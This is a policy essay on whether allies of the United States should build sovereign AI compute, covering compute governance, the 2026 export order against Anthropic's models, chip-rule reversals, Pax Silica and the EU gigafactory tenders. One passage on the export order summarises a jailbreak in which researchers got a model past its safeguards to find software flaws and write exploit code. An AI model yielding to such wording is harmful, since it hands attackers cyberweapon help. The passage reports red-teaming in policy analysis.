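# Allied Sovereign AI Computing as a Hedge Against an Unreliable United States

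## Why some want advanced AI computing kept in a few allied states

Since 2024, governments allied or friendly with the United States have put public money into AI data centers and AI models of their own. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all have such programs. Their reasons range from jobs to better models in local languages. Some are doing this because they no longer count on the United States to keep supplying chips, cloud services and AI models.

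Some people who worry about dangerous AI, and some foreign-policy analysts, want the most advanced AI computing to stay within a few allied states, where someone could spot and stop a dangerous project and no one would have to rush for fear of falling behind. An ally that builds its own supply may weaken that arrangement, but it may also limit the power of the arrangement's strongest member, the United States. Which of these is closer to the truth depends largely on the assumptions behind the arrangement. The case for it starts from some facts about hardware.

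### What compute is and who makes it

Compute means the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to build and run AI models. Developers train a model by passing huge amounts of data through a neural network, a program whose billions of internal numbers change slightly with each pass until the program does its task well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day, takes thousands of chips working together as one machine in a single cluster. Inference breaks up into many smaller jobs and continues for as long as the model has users.

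The case for governing AI through its hardware owes most to Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They treat compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the instructions that determine how a model learns), all of which depend on skilled people. They then ask which of these a government could control.

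Computing power is easier for governments to control than data, algorithms or trained models, for four reasons. A large training run is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A government can stop a shipment of chips, whereas anyone who gets hold of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Inspectors can calculate computing power by multiplying the known speed of each type of chip by the number of chips. And very few companies can make the chips.

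Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this concentration a chokepoint where policy can shape who has access.

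AI talent has no such chokepoint. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers and the United States attracts the most talented ones. Researchers can move and take their knowledge with them, and a country's universities need years to train more, while a data center is useful from the day it opens.

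Sastry and colleagues describe several ways governments could use computing power to oversee AI. Governments could require cloud companies to report large training runs, or keep an international registry of chips. They could also limit how many chips may connect to one another, or require several parties to consent before a risky run begins. In early 2024, some of these measures were at the pilot stage and others still needed basic research. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that none of them would detect a small, specialized model with a dangerous ability.

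### Where the compute is

Most writers quote figures from May 2025, when Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI, found that about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Germany, Japan and France, which have long experience with supercomputing, had become marginal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give nearly the same split for 2025, with 14% for China, and put the European Union below 5%. They also note that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the single site Amazon runs with the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

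Much of what has appeared since repeats the May 2025 count. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, puts the combined share of the United States and China at 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, but its footnote leads back to the 2025 data. Those shares may be out of date, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

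A newer count, added to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, estimates from customs records and domestic production estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The lower American figure does not indicate a decline, because the older count measured the performance of known clusters at a single date, while this one measures the flow of chips over more than four years. The American share seems to be rising. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that uses the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If the newsletter copied the numbers correctly, American dominance grew during the years when the allies began to build.

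China's share is the least certain of these figures. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, since outsiders can verify only some of the systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that rates every chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100 and so ignores memory and software. That would be about a sixth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world, though the dates may not match and the Chinese figure includes chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries. ChinaTalk claims its estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

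Smuggling is a large part of why chips are hard to control. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes foreign cloud computing that Chinese customers rent, which US rules generally permit. So chips are still hard to count and withhold, though easier than data or talent. Counting them should be much easier among allies that share records and cooperate on customs.

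National shares of AI compute can mislead in two ways. First, chips may be in a different country from the company that owns them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and some of their chips are in other countries. Second, most chips do not train frontier models. Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, although their use is growing faster than the total. A country's share of chips is therefore a rough guide to what it could do at the frontier and a poor guide to what it is doing there now.

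### From countable chips to a strategy

Even if compute can be controlled, the question of who should hold it remains open. The options Sastry and colleagues discuss include spreading AI development across more countries and building one joint international megaproject. The co-authors disagree about which options are desirable, and they warn that careless controls could centralize power. The compute-concentration strategy adds a political choice to their technical case. It holds that most advanced compute should stay within a few allied states so that those states can detect and limit dangerous development. The argument for it has four premises.

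1. Few actors can build frontier models, because few can get enough advanced chips, and this will stay true for some years. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the Chinese technology company, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.
2. The largest training runs are too big to hide. On the trends that researchers described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machine of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine typical nuclear power plants. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers* the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.
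3. A group of states with a clear lead feels less pressure to race, and so has less reason to skip tests or release a system early.
4. Developers and governments in the lead use the time they gain for safety work, such as evaluating models, studying how they fail and agreeing on rules.

Chip counts and power figures support the claims about scarcity and visibility. For example, Epoch AI has published an estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. The claims about racing and safety are predictions about how companies and governments will behave, which chip counts cannot confirm.

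In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues made the political case for keeping frontier AI development "concentrated in democratic countries". A country that hosts compute can tax it, regulate its use and decide who gets access, so the location of data centers will influence who sets the rules for AI. The United States leads now, but its grid is short of capacity, local opposition to data centers is growing, and many foreign customers need some of their computing done at home. The paper's financial model of data centers shows that speed of construction matters most. Allies can supply sites, capital and electricity. The United States generates less electricity than China, and the gap is widening, but the United States, its major allies and India together generate much more than China.

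The coalition they have in mind is a loose, informal network. Members would speed up approval of each other's investments, do joint research on AI safety and security, and report incidents to a common standard. Its proponents want Washington to lead because they fear that middle powers (states with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI) will otherwise strike their own deals with Beijing or form blocs without the Americans. They already see signs of this in a data center venture of more than $30 billion between France and the United Arab Emirates. They also want the United States to work with the Gulf monarchies, but not to rely on them heavily, because of Gulf ties to the Chinese government and the region's wars.

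They make two arguments about safety. The first is that the closer the race, the more tempted democracies will be to cut corners, so a clear lead makes real oversight more likely. They add that democracies need to stay ahead but do not need a monopoly. The second is that an AI race led by authoritarian states would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents, because such states suppress dissent, set targets centrally and punish people who report bad news. They cite Chernobyl and the destruction of the Aral Sea, and they quote Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, who says authoritarian regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions regarding powerful AI systems".

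The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of two Soviet disasters and one expert's judgment, with no comparison to the record of democracies, which have had accidents of their own, including the Fukushima nuclear accident. An AI laboratory in a free country can also keep its failures secret unless the law requires it to report them.

The proposal's stated aim is to shift relative progress toward the democratic world without accelerating AI overall. Yet most of its domestic measures would help democracies build faster, and it rejects a moratorium on data centers. Faster building would widen their lead, which is meant to provide time for safety work, but they would gain that time only if they then chose to go slower than they could.

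### What the strategy assumes about the United States

The four premises cover scarce chips, visible training runs, racing and safety work, but not how the state with the most advanced AI compute, currently the United States, would treat its allies. To accept the strategy, an ally has to believe that this state will stay lawful, predictable and willing to share. Courts, legislatures and treaties would have to keep binding a government with far more AI than any other. Access to chips and models would have to stay stable through elections and trade quarrels. The leading state would also have to share the models themselves, some of the income, and knowledge of what goes on in the biggest data centers.

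If the United States proves unreliable, the case for keeping advanced AI computing in a few allied states weakens for its allies. France and South Korea can't inspect a training run in Texas any more than one in Inner Mongolia, so they depend on US officials to share what they learn. The allies gave up, or never built, the means to check for themselves because they expected a friendly government to do it. A US lead that reduces racing with China may also prompt allies who fear exclusion to start their own AI efforts.

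Phillips-Robins and colleagues know this is a weak point. They write that allied worries about US reliability are "understandable", but that American technology, capital and leadership remain indispensable in AI. That is probably right for now, and it explains why allies must deal with Washington, but it gives them no reason to trust it. They propose making American commitments more durable. Their model is the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers of access to advanced chips partly by their security relationship with the United States, and they suggest that a successor might be negotiated with allies instead of imposed unilaterally. They also welcome Pax Silica, the Trump administration's agreement with partner states on secure AI supply chains, as a first step, but complain that Washington has given few signs of how it will put the wider coalition into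 practice.

Segal warns that if Washington politicizes its relations with its AI companies, foreign partners may mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly.

Parts of the Carnegie paper could support an ally's case for building its own compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a state without domestic compute may find its military's access throttled or cut in a crisis, that nobody can stockpile AI capabilities, and that even a single-digit share of the world's compute may be enough to impose real costs on others if its holder can credibly take it offline. They see authoritarian rivals as the main threat, but nothing in their reasoning limits it to those rivals.

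### Hedging, sovereign AI and breaking away

Hedging means keeping a partnership while building alternatives in case the partner fails or turns hostile. Like insurance, it costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. A state hedging against the United States still buys from it, hosts its companies and shares intelligence with it. A state that breaks away gives up the partnership and tries to replace what it provided.

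Most of this happens under the name "sovereign AI," which people use for quite different things. CNAS counts a project as sovereign when a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts material public money into domestic compute, models or data. By June 2026 it had counted 185 such projects, 59% of them in infrastructure such as data centers. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* instead defines sovereignty as the ability of countries outside the United States and China to house and control critical parts of the technology. The World Economic Forum's definition, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists alongside others, is about relying less on foreign AI. A cloud for the Abu Dhabi government that runs on Nvidia chips in an Oracle system easily meets the CNAS definition, but whether it meets the other two is debatable.

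Motives for sovereign AI vary as much as its definitions. CNAS lists security, economic gain, culture and autonomy, but only the wish for autonomy directly concerns dependence on the United States or China. A language model for a neglected language may be sovereign AI without being a hedge against anyone, since its backers might want it just as much if they fully trusted Washington.

CSET prefers the term "partial sovereignty" for a range of positions in which a state controls some layers of the technology and depends on others for the rest. It cites France as a country driven mainly by technological sovereignty. France backs its own model developer, Mistral, and European data centers, but still gets most of its chips and underlying technology from American firms. Singapore works with both American and Chinese suppliers and tries to keep control of governance, data and applications.

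By that measure, nearly every program so far is a hedge. More than three fifths of the projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. Projects that disclose no foreign partner may still rely on foreign chips, which they can buy without naming a partner. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China that could do without American technology in the near term.

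GZERO Media reports that in September 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment in a "third way" that would make the world less dependent on the United States and China. For now, such a pool would still run mostly on American-designed chips.

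## US actions that made allies doubt their access to AI

On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

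In June, users in London and Tokyo lost access to a leading AI model overnight because they were foreigners. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States enforced export controls (legal limits on sending goods, software or access to foreigners) to restrict access to an AI model. Its earlier export controls on AI were mostly meant to keep advanced chips away from China. Europeans' earlier complaints about depending on American technology concerned issues such as the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, and the dispute over whether Microsoft had cut off the email of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor.

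### From launch to restoration

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. In April the company gave the first Mythos model only to selected companies and agencies, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

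Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and a client note by a law firm, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), together give this sequence:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases both models.
- 12 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposes the license requirement, and Anthropic shuts both models down.
- 26 June: Lutnick exempts "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The organizations that get it back are American.
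- 30 June: Lutnick withdraws the requirement for both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide. It is still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners abroad.

The trouble began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lutnick's stated reason, in a 12 June letter obtained by Reuters, was the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).

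Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. By the same standard, it said, the government would have to stop nearly every new model release in the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set a transparent, fair process based on technical grounds.

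When the order ended, Anthropic reported that in its own tests, several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic was losing business over the charge it was testing, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But anyone with the Amazon report can check the claim by giving the same requests to the other models.

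To get the order lifted, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg article *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

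### A security measure or a punishment

Anthropic was already in court with the Trump administration. In March, after the two sides failed to renegotiate a contract, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government generally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The government had reportedly never before publicly applied it to an American company. Anthropic filed two suits. An appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, while a federal judge paused it with a preliminary injunction, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). On 5 June, a week before the order, the administration told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts read this as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

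Rozenshtein summarizes the government's side as told by David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House. Sacks said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order as a last resort when it refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He denied that it rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of the risks of frontier models (S&P Global, 2026).

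People who suspect the order was meant to punish Anthropic point out that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The evidence, at least as Anthropic describes it, was too weak to justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

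Some later events fit the security explanation better. Two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back its new GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI faced no license requirement, but a grudge against Anthropic would hardly explain the request. The dispute also ended once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, while the Pentagon's designation was still in court. Hegseth's remarks show that he was pleased, but they are weak evidence of why Lutnick acted. The most likely explanation is a genuine security scare that officials handled more harshly than they would have with a company they liked.

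Neither motive would reassure allies. If the order was a security measure, it did not exempt friendly governments, and such scares will probably become more common as models get better at hacking. If it was a punishment, people in Germany and Canada lost a tool over a contract dispute in Washington that had nothing to do with them.

### What the order meant for allies

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for its staff. A law firm's guide in the National Law Review (2026) advised companies to check whether sales software or coding tools used by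 their foreign employees were sending requests to the two models in the background.

The practical damage was limited. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most foreign customers could switch to a slightly weaker one, which they needed for less than three weeks. Security teams that used Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities in their own systems had more to lose, and those outside the United States waited longer to get it back.

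Chatham House, a London think tank, mentions attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI, but doesn't say which governments made them or quote any allied official. It expects US allies to keep competing for access, and warns that a scheme limited to some countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between members and non-members. Members would have a better place within the American system, but Washington could still change the terms. Macron called for a "third way" in September, but France had been backing its own model developer since long before the order, so the order is at most part of the reason.

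Chatham House also objects on safety grounds, arguing that stopping a model just before or after release does not slow development of the next one. It also says that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves allied officials with less evidence about what the models can do, at a time when they may have to respond together to a financial crash or a large cyberattack. That is a problem for the compute-concentration strategy, under which allies would rely on the United States to detect danger and share what it knows.

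The legal claim behind the order may matter for longer than the outage. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a rule. The department had used these letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter cut off all US allies, but Kessler told Congress that it went through no interagency review and needed no formal sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments.

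The department also treated remote use of a model as an export. Its own export control office had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that foreigners who use software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, are not receiving an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also objects that the letter covered the models themselves and did not specify any controlled information they might reveal.

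Mayer Brown says the order could be read narrowly, as an attempt only to stop dangerous hacking output, or broadly, so that nearly any American AI service with foreign users could need a license. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department exceeded its authority. Lutnick's withdrawal of the license requirement left that question open. According to S&P Global, Kessler also warned AI companies at the July hearing that his office can restrict their models if they ignore the June executive order, which set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

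### Two earlier reversals over chips

Allies had already seen American rules on chips change quickly. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. States under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy essentially none. Most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import.

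The middle tier included many friends of the United States, such as India, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also included Poland, Portugal and Greece, which belong to both NATO and the EU, so the rule split the European single market. A government in that tier that wanted a very large data center would have had to stay under its cap or rely on companies that Washington had approved.

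On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule and not enforce it. This was good news for the capped countries, at least in the short run. But it wasted four months of planning around the tiers, and the middle tier's access once again depended on individual licenses and negotiations. The rule's defenders could argue that governments can plan around a cap, even an unwelcome one.

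The second reversal concerned China. In April 2025 the administration required a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed for Chinese customers to comply with earlier limits. It changed its mind in July. No ally lost anything by this, so it is weak evidence that Washington would withhold chips from allies. But it does make American licensing harder to predict, because the administration changed its position on the same chip within months. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists the episode alongside the Anthropic order as a reason for middle powers to worry. It adds that US rules apply to some chipmaking equipment that other countries produce with American technology.

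An ally that had already imported its chips would have kept them through both reversals. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so the company could withdraw it within hours, and an ally would not have regained access just by owning a data center.

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

While the United States was making access to AI less certain, it was also asking partners to commit to working with it. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from critical minerals through chips and data centers to models. Members are supposed to cooperate on joint projects and export controls and to reduce their reliance on China. In return they get access to shared investment opportunities. At a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, American officials added $50 million in foreign assistance and a platform called Pax Pass for moving valuable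 AI supply chain products between members, as IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports.

By September 2026 Pax Silica had 24 signatories, among them Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the UAE and the Philippines. At the June summit, officials named Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina as new signatories. The European Union joined in late June after initial opposition from France, which Brookings cites as an example of Europe's divisions. Brookings argues that Japan and South Korea joined even earlier, despite growing suspicion of the United States, because middle powers had no framework of their own.

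The dates support that explanation. The Commerce Department's order was still in force when officials announced that Germany and the Netherlands had signed, and citizens of both countries could not use Fable 5. Their governments evidently thought the benefits of joining were worth the risk, or that staying out would not reduce it.

China started a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July, with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals that the United States wants, joined both that organization and Pax Silica. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling partners that they cannot join both. The department addressed the draft to the 35 signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement, a broader and largely symbolic declaration from June. Officials wrote that signing Pax Silica is a commitment and that no country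 can combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to the Reuters text republished by TechCentral.

The draft does not mention China. Brookings concludes that the wording is broad enough to cover joint projects that have nothing to do with Beijing, and that governments in Tokyo, Seoul, Berlin and Brussels should ask whether Pax Silica members may build any independent capacity together. That reading may be broader than the officials intended. One of them told Reuters anonymously that "you can't have it both ways" and gave an initiative designed by China as an example. But this administration or a later one could apply the wording to a European and Japanese computing project if it decided that the project competed with American firms. Allies have reason to want narrower wording before they accept anything like it.

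Reuters could not establish whether or when the State Department would send the letter, and the department declined to comment. In late August, Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, reported that the letter had not been sent and was not a binding decision. It is unclear whether the department has sent it since.

Since then Washington has tried to turn the declaration into a working organization. On 15 November ten Pax Silica members (the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom) signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed to set up working groups and proposed five, on subjects such as supply chains and security. They also agreed that the way to reduce "excessive dependencies" is to diversify suppliers and build capabilities across the member countries. An ally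 could cite that sentence in defense of its own data centers more easily than anything Reuters quoted from the draft letter. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed, but the signing took place at a retreat for the initiative's founders, so this may reflect who was invited more than a new dispute.

The Philippines, a US treaty ally, joined Pax Silica in April and would host the initiative's first industrial hub, a 4,000-acre site on the island of Luzon that would include semiconductor production. Seven months later, the two governments had not signed the agreement on how to run the hub. During President Trump's visit to Manila in November, the Philippine ambassador to Washington said key terms needed more negotiation, while thousands of Filipinos protested against the project, according to Common Dreams' *80+ Groups Urge Congress to Halt Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ Mineral Project*. Both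 governments still hoped to sign before the end of the year.

Angelo Kairos dela Cruz, who heads a climate policy group in Manila, complained that nobody had explained who would own the hub's land, its data or the chips made there. *Pax Silica debate a 'straw man'?* (2026) reports that his group expects the Philippines to control only the raw materials and labor.

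## The European Union's AI gigafactories

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, sixteen months before the Anthropic order, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the European Union's largest plan for AI computing of its own. The plan was for five "AI gigafactories", data centers several times more powerful than Europe's best public supercomputers. She tied it to €20 billion of public and private money (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, *The AI Gigafactory*, 2026).

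Independence is one of the plan's stated purposes. In September 2025 von der Leyen called a European AI "essential for our future independence" (quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026). The Commission warned in a June 2026 report that dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers exposes data to foreign access and puts continuity of service at risk. It also listed the five largest cloud providers in the EU, all American, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The other purposes are economic. The plan is supposed to give start-ups, researchers and public administrations computing power they could not otherwise afford.

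### From the Paris summit to the call for tenders

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) runs the program. It is an EU body that pools money from the Union and participating countries to buy supercomputers, and already oversees 19 smaller sites known as AI factories. On 9 April 2025, EuroHPC JU invited companies to submit non-binding proposals for gigafactories by 20 June.

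The Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 76 or 77, depending on the account. According to Science|Business, they covered 60 sites in 16 member states and totaled €230 billion. Euronews' *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says* (2025) reports that most came from Europeans, although investors from elsewhere could take part. The respondents expected to buy at least three million of the latest GPUs, BeBeez reports. But expressing interest required very little of a company, and an industry representative told Science|Business at the time that he doubted 70 groups were able and willing to follow through.

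EuroHPC JU planned to open the formal competition in the last quarter of 2025, but it lacked the legal authority until January 2026, when Regulation 2026/150 amended its founding law. Under the regulation, a gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factory. A member state that wants to host one must promise its share of the money before the competition opens. The EU can exclude companies from outside the participating countries if their involvement would harm its security or autonomy.

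The competition opened on 30 July 2026, about seven months late, for up to seven sites instead of five. Eighteen member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists ten of them as possible hosts. The Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are competing for medium-sized sites, and Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain for large ones. The other eight, including Ireland and Sweden, only contribute money. The Netherlands and Austria did not sign, although groups from both countries had shown interest in 2025.

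### How the financing works

The public bodies will buy computing time from the gigafactories but will not own them or pay to build them. Regulation 2026/150 allowed support either as an upfront contribution toward the equipment or as a promise to buy computing time once the site is running. EuroHPC JU's guidance before the call let bidders choose between the two, but the final rules, in its *Tender Specifications* (2026), allow only the promise to buy. Governments become a large, reliable customer whose contract should make it easier for the builders to raise money.

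1. A consortium of companies, investors and public entities draws up a plan for a site and bids a price for each hour of computing on each type of chip. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory needs an investment of at least €4 to 5 billion.
2. A winning consortium signs a framework contract lasting six and a half years, together with a first purchase contract. It then has up to 18 months to open.
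3. Once the site passes a technical audit, the EU and the participating states start paying for a guaranteed share of its computing time. They pay in installments over five years.
4. If the next EU budget provides more money, they sign further purchase contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its contribution, so public purchases can cover about a third of that cost. In the guidance, equipment included chips, memory, storage, networking, cooling and software. The consortium pays for the building, the site's utilities, the staff and the electricity.

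EuroHPC JU has divided the seven sites into two groups, or lots, by size. Each site grows in two phases.

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
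| EU money per site in phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing in phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

At these ceilings the EU would spend €5 billion on seven sites, and the states' matching share would bring the public total to €10 billion. EuroHPC JU hopes to attract more than €20 billion in private investment, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Most press reports added the public and private figures and reported a €30 billion program.

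The €10 billion is income that a consortium earns for computing it has delivered, so investors must fund construction first. Seven sites at €4 to 5 billion each would need €28 to 35 billion, all of which the consortia must finance themselves and earn back, partly from public customers.

The €10 billion is also a maximum, and the program may not reach it. Because of the 17% limit, a large site could receive the full €1 billion from the EU only if its computing equipment cost about €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate for an entire gigafactory. A site that grows past its minimum size gets no EU money above its ceiling.

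e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, a Czech newspaper article, describes public support as half of the €20 billion first planned. That is right only if the €20 billion of 2025 was all public money, and Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou describe it as a mix of public and private.

### Why only €1 billion is firm

The EU's current seven-year budget, which ends in December 2027, includes €1 billion for the gigafactories. That is enough for phase 1 at four medium sites (€400 million) and three large ones (€600 million). The contracts legally commit the EU to only that amount.

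The other €4 billion depends on decisions that EU governments and the European Parliament have yet to make. They must agree on a budget for 2028 to 2034, set up a successor to EuroHPC JU, approve a financing plan and then approve the funding for each year. The states' pledges for phase 2 are also only indicative. About €2 billion of the €10 billion is firm, including the states' matching share for phase 1.

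The Commission's firm commitment to a bidder comes to roughly €40 million a year for a medium site and €80 million for a large one, over five years. In return, the bidder must submit a binding plan for growing to full size, even though the public purchases meant to support that growth may never happen. The Commission could hardly have promised more, because EU programs cannot spend from a budget that does not yet exist. Waiting for the next budget would have taken at least another year.

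### What "100,000 chips" means

When the call opened, ABC News and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported that each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. Under the tender, that minimum applies only to the three large sites in phase 2, which has no firm funding. The phase 2 minimum for a medium site is 75,000. With the money now available, the minimum is 40,000 for a large site and 25,000 for a medium one.

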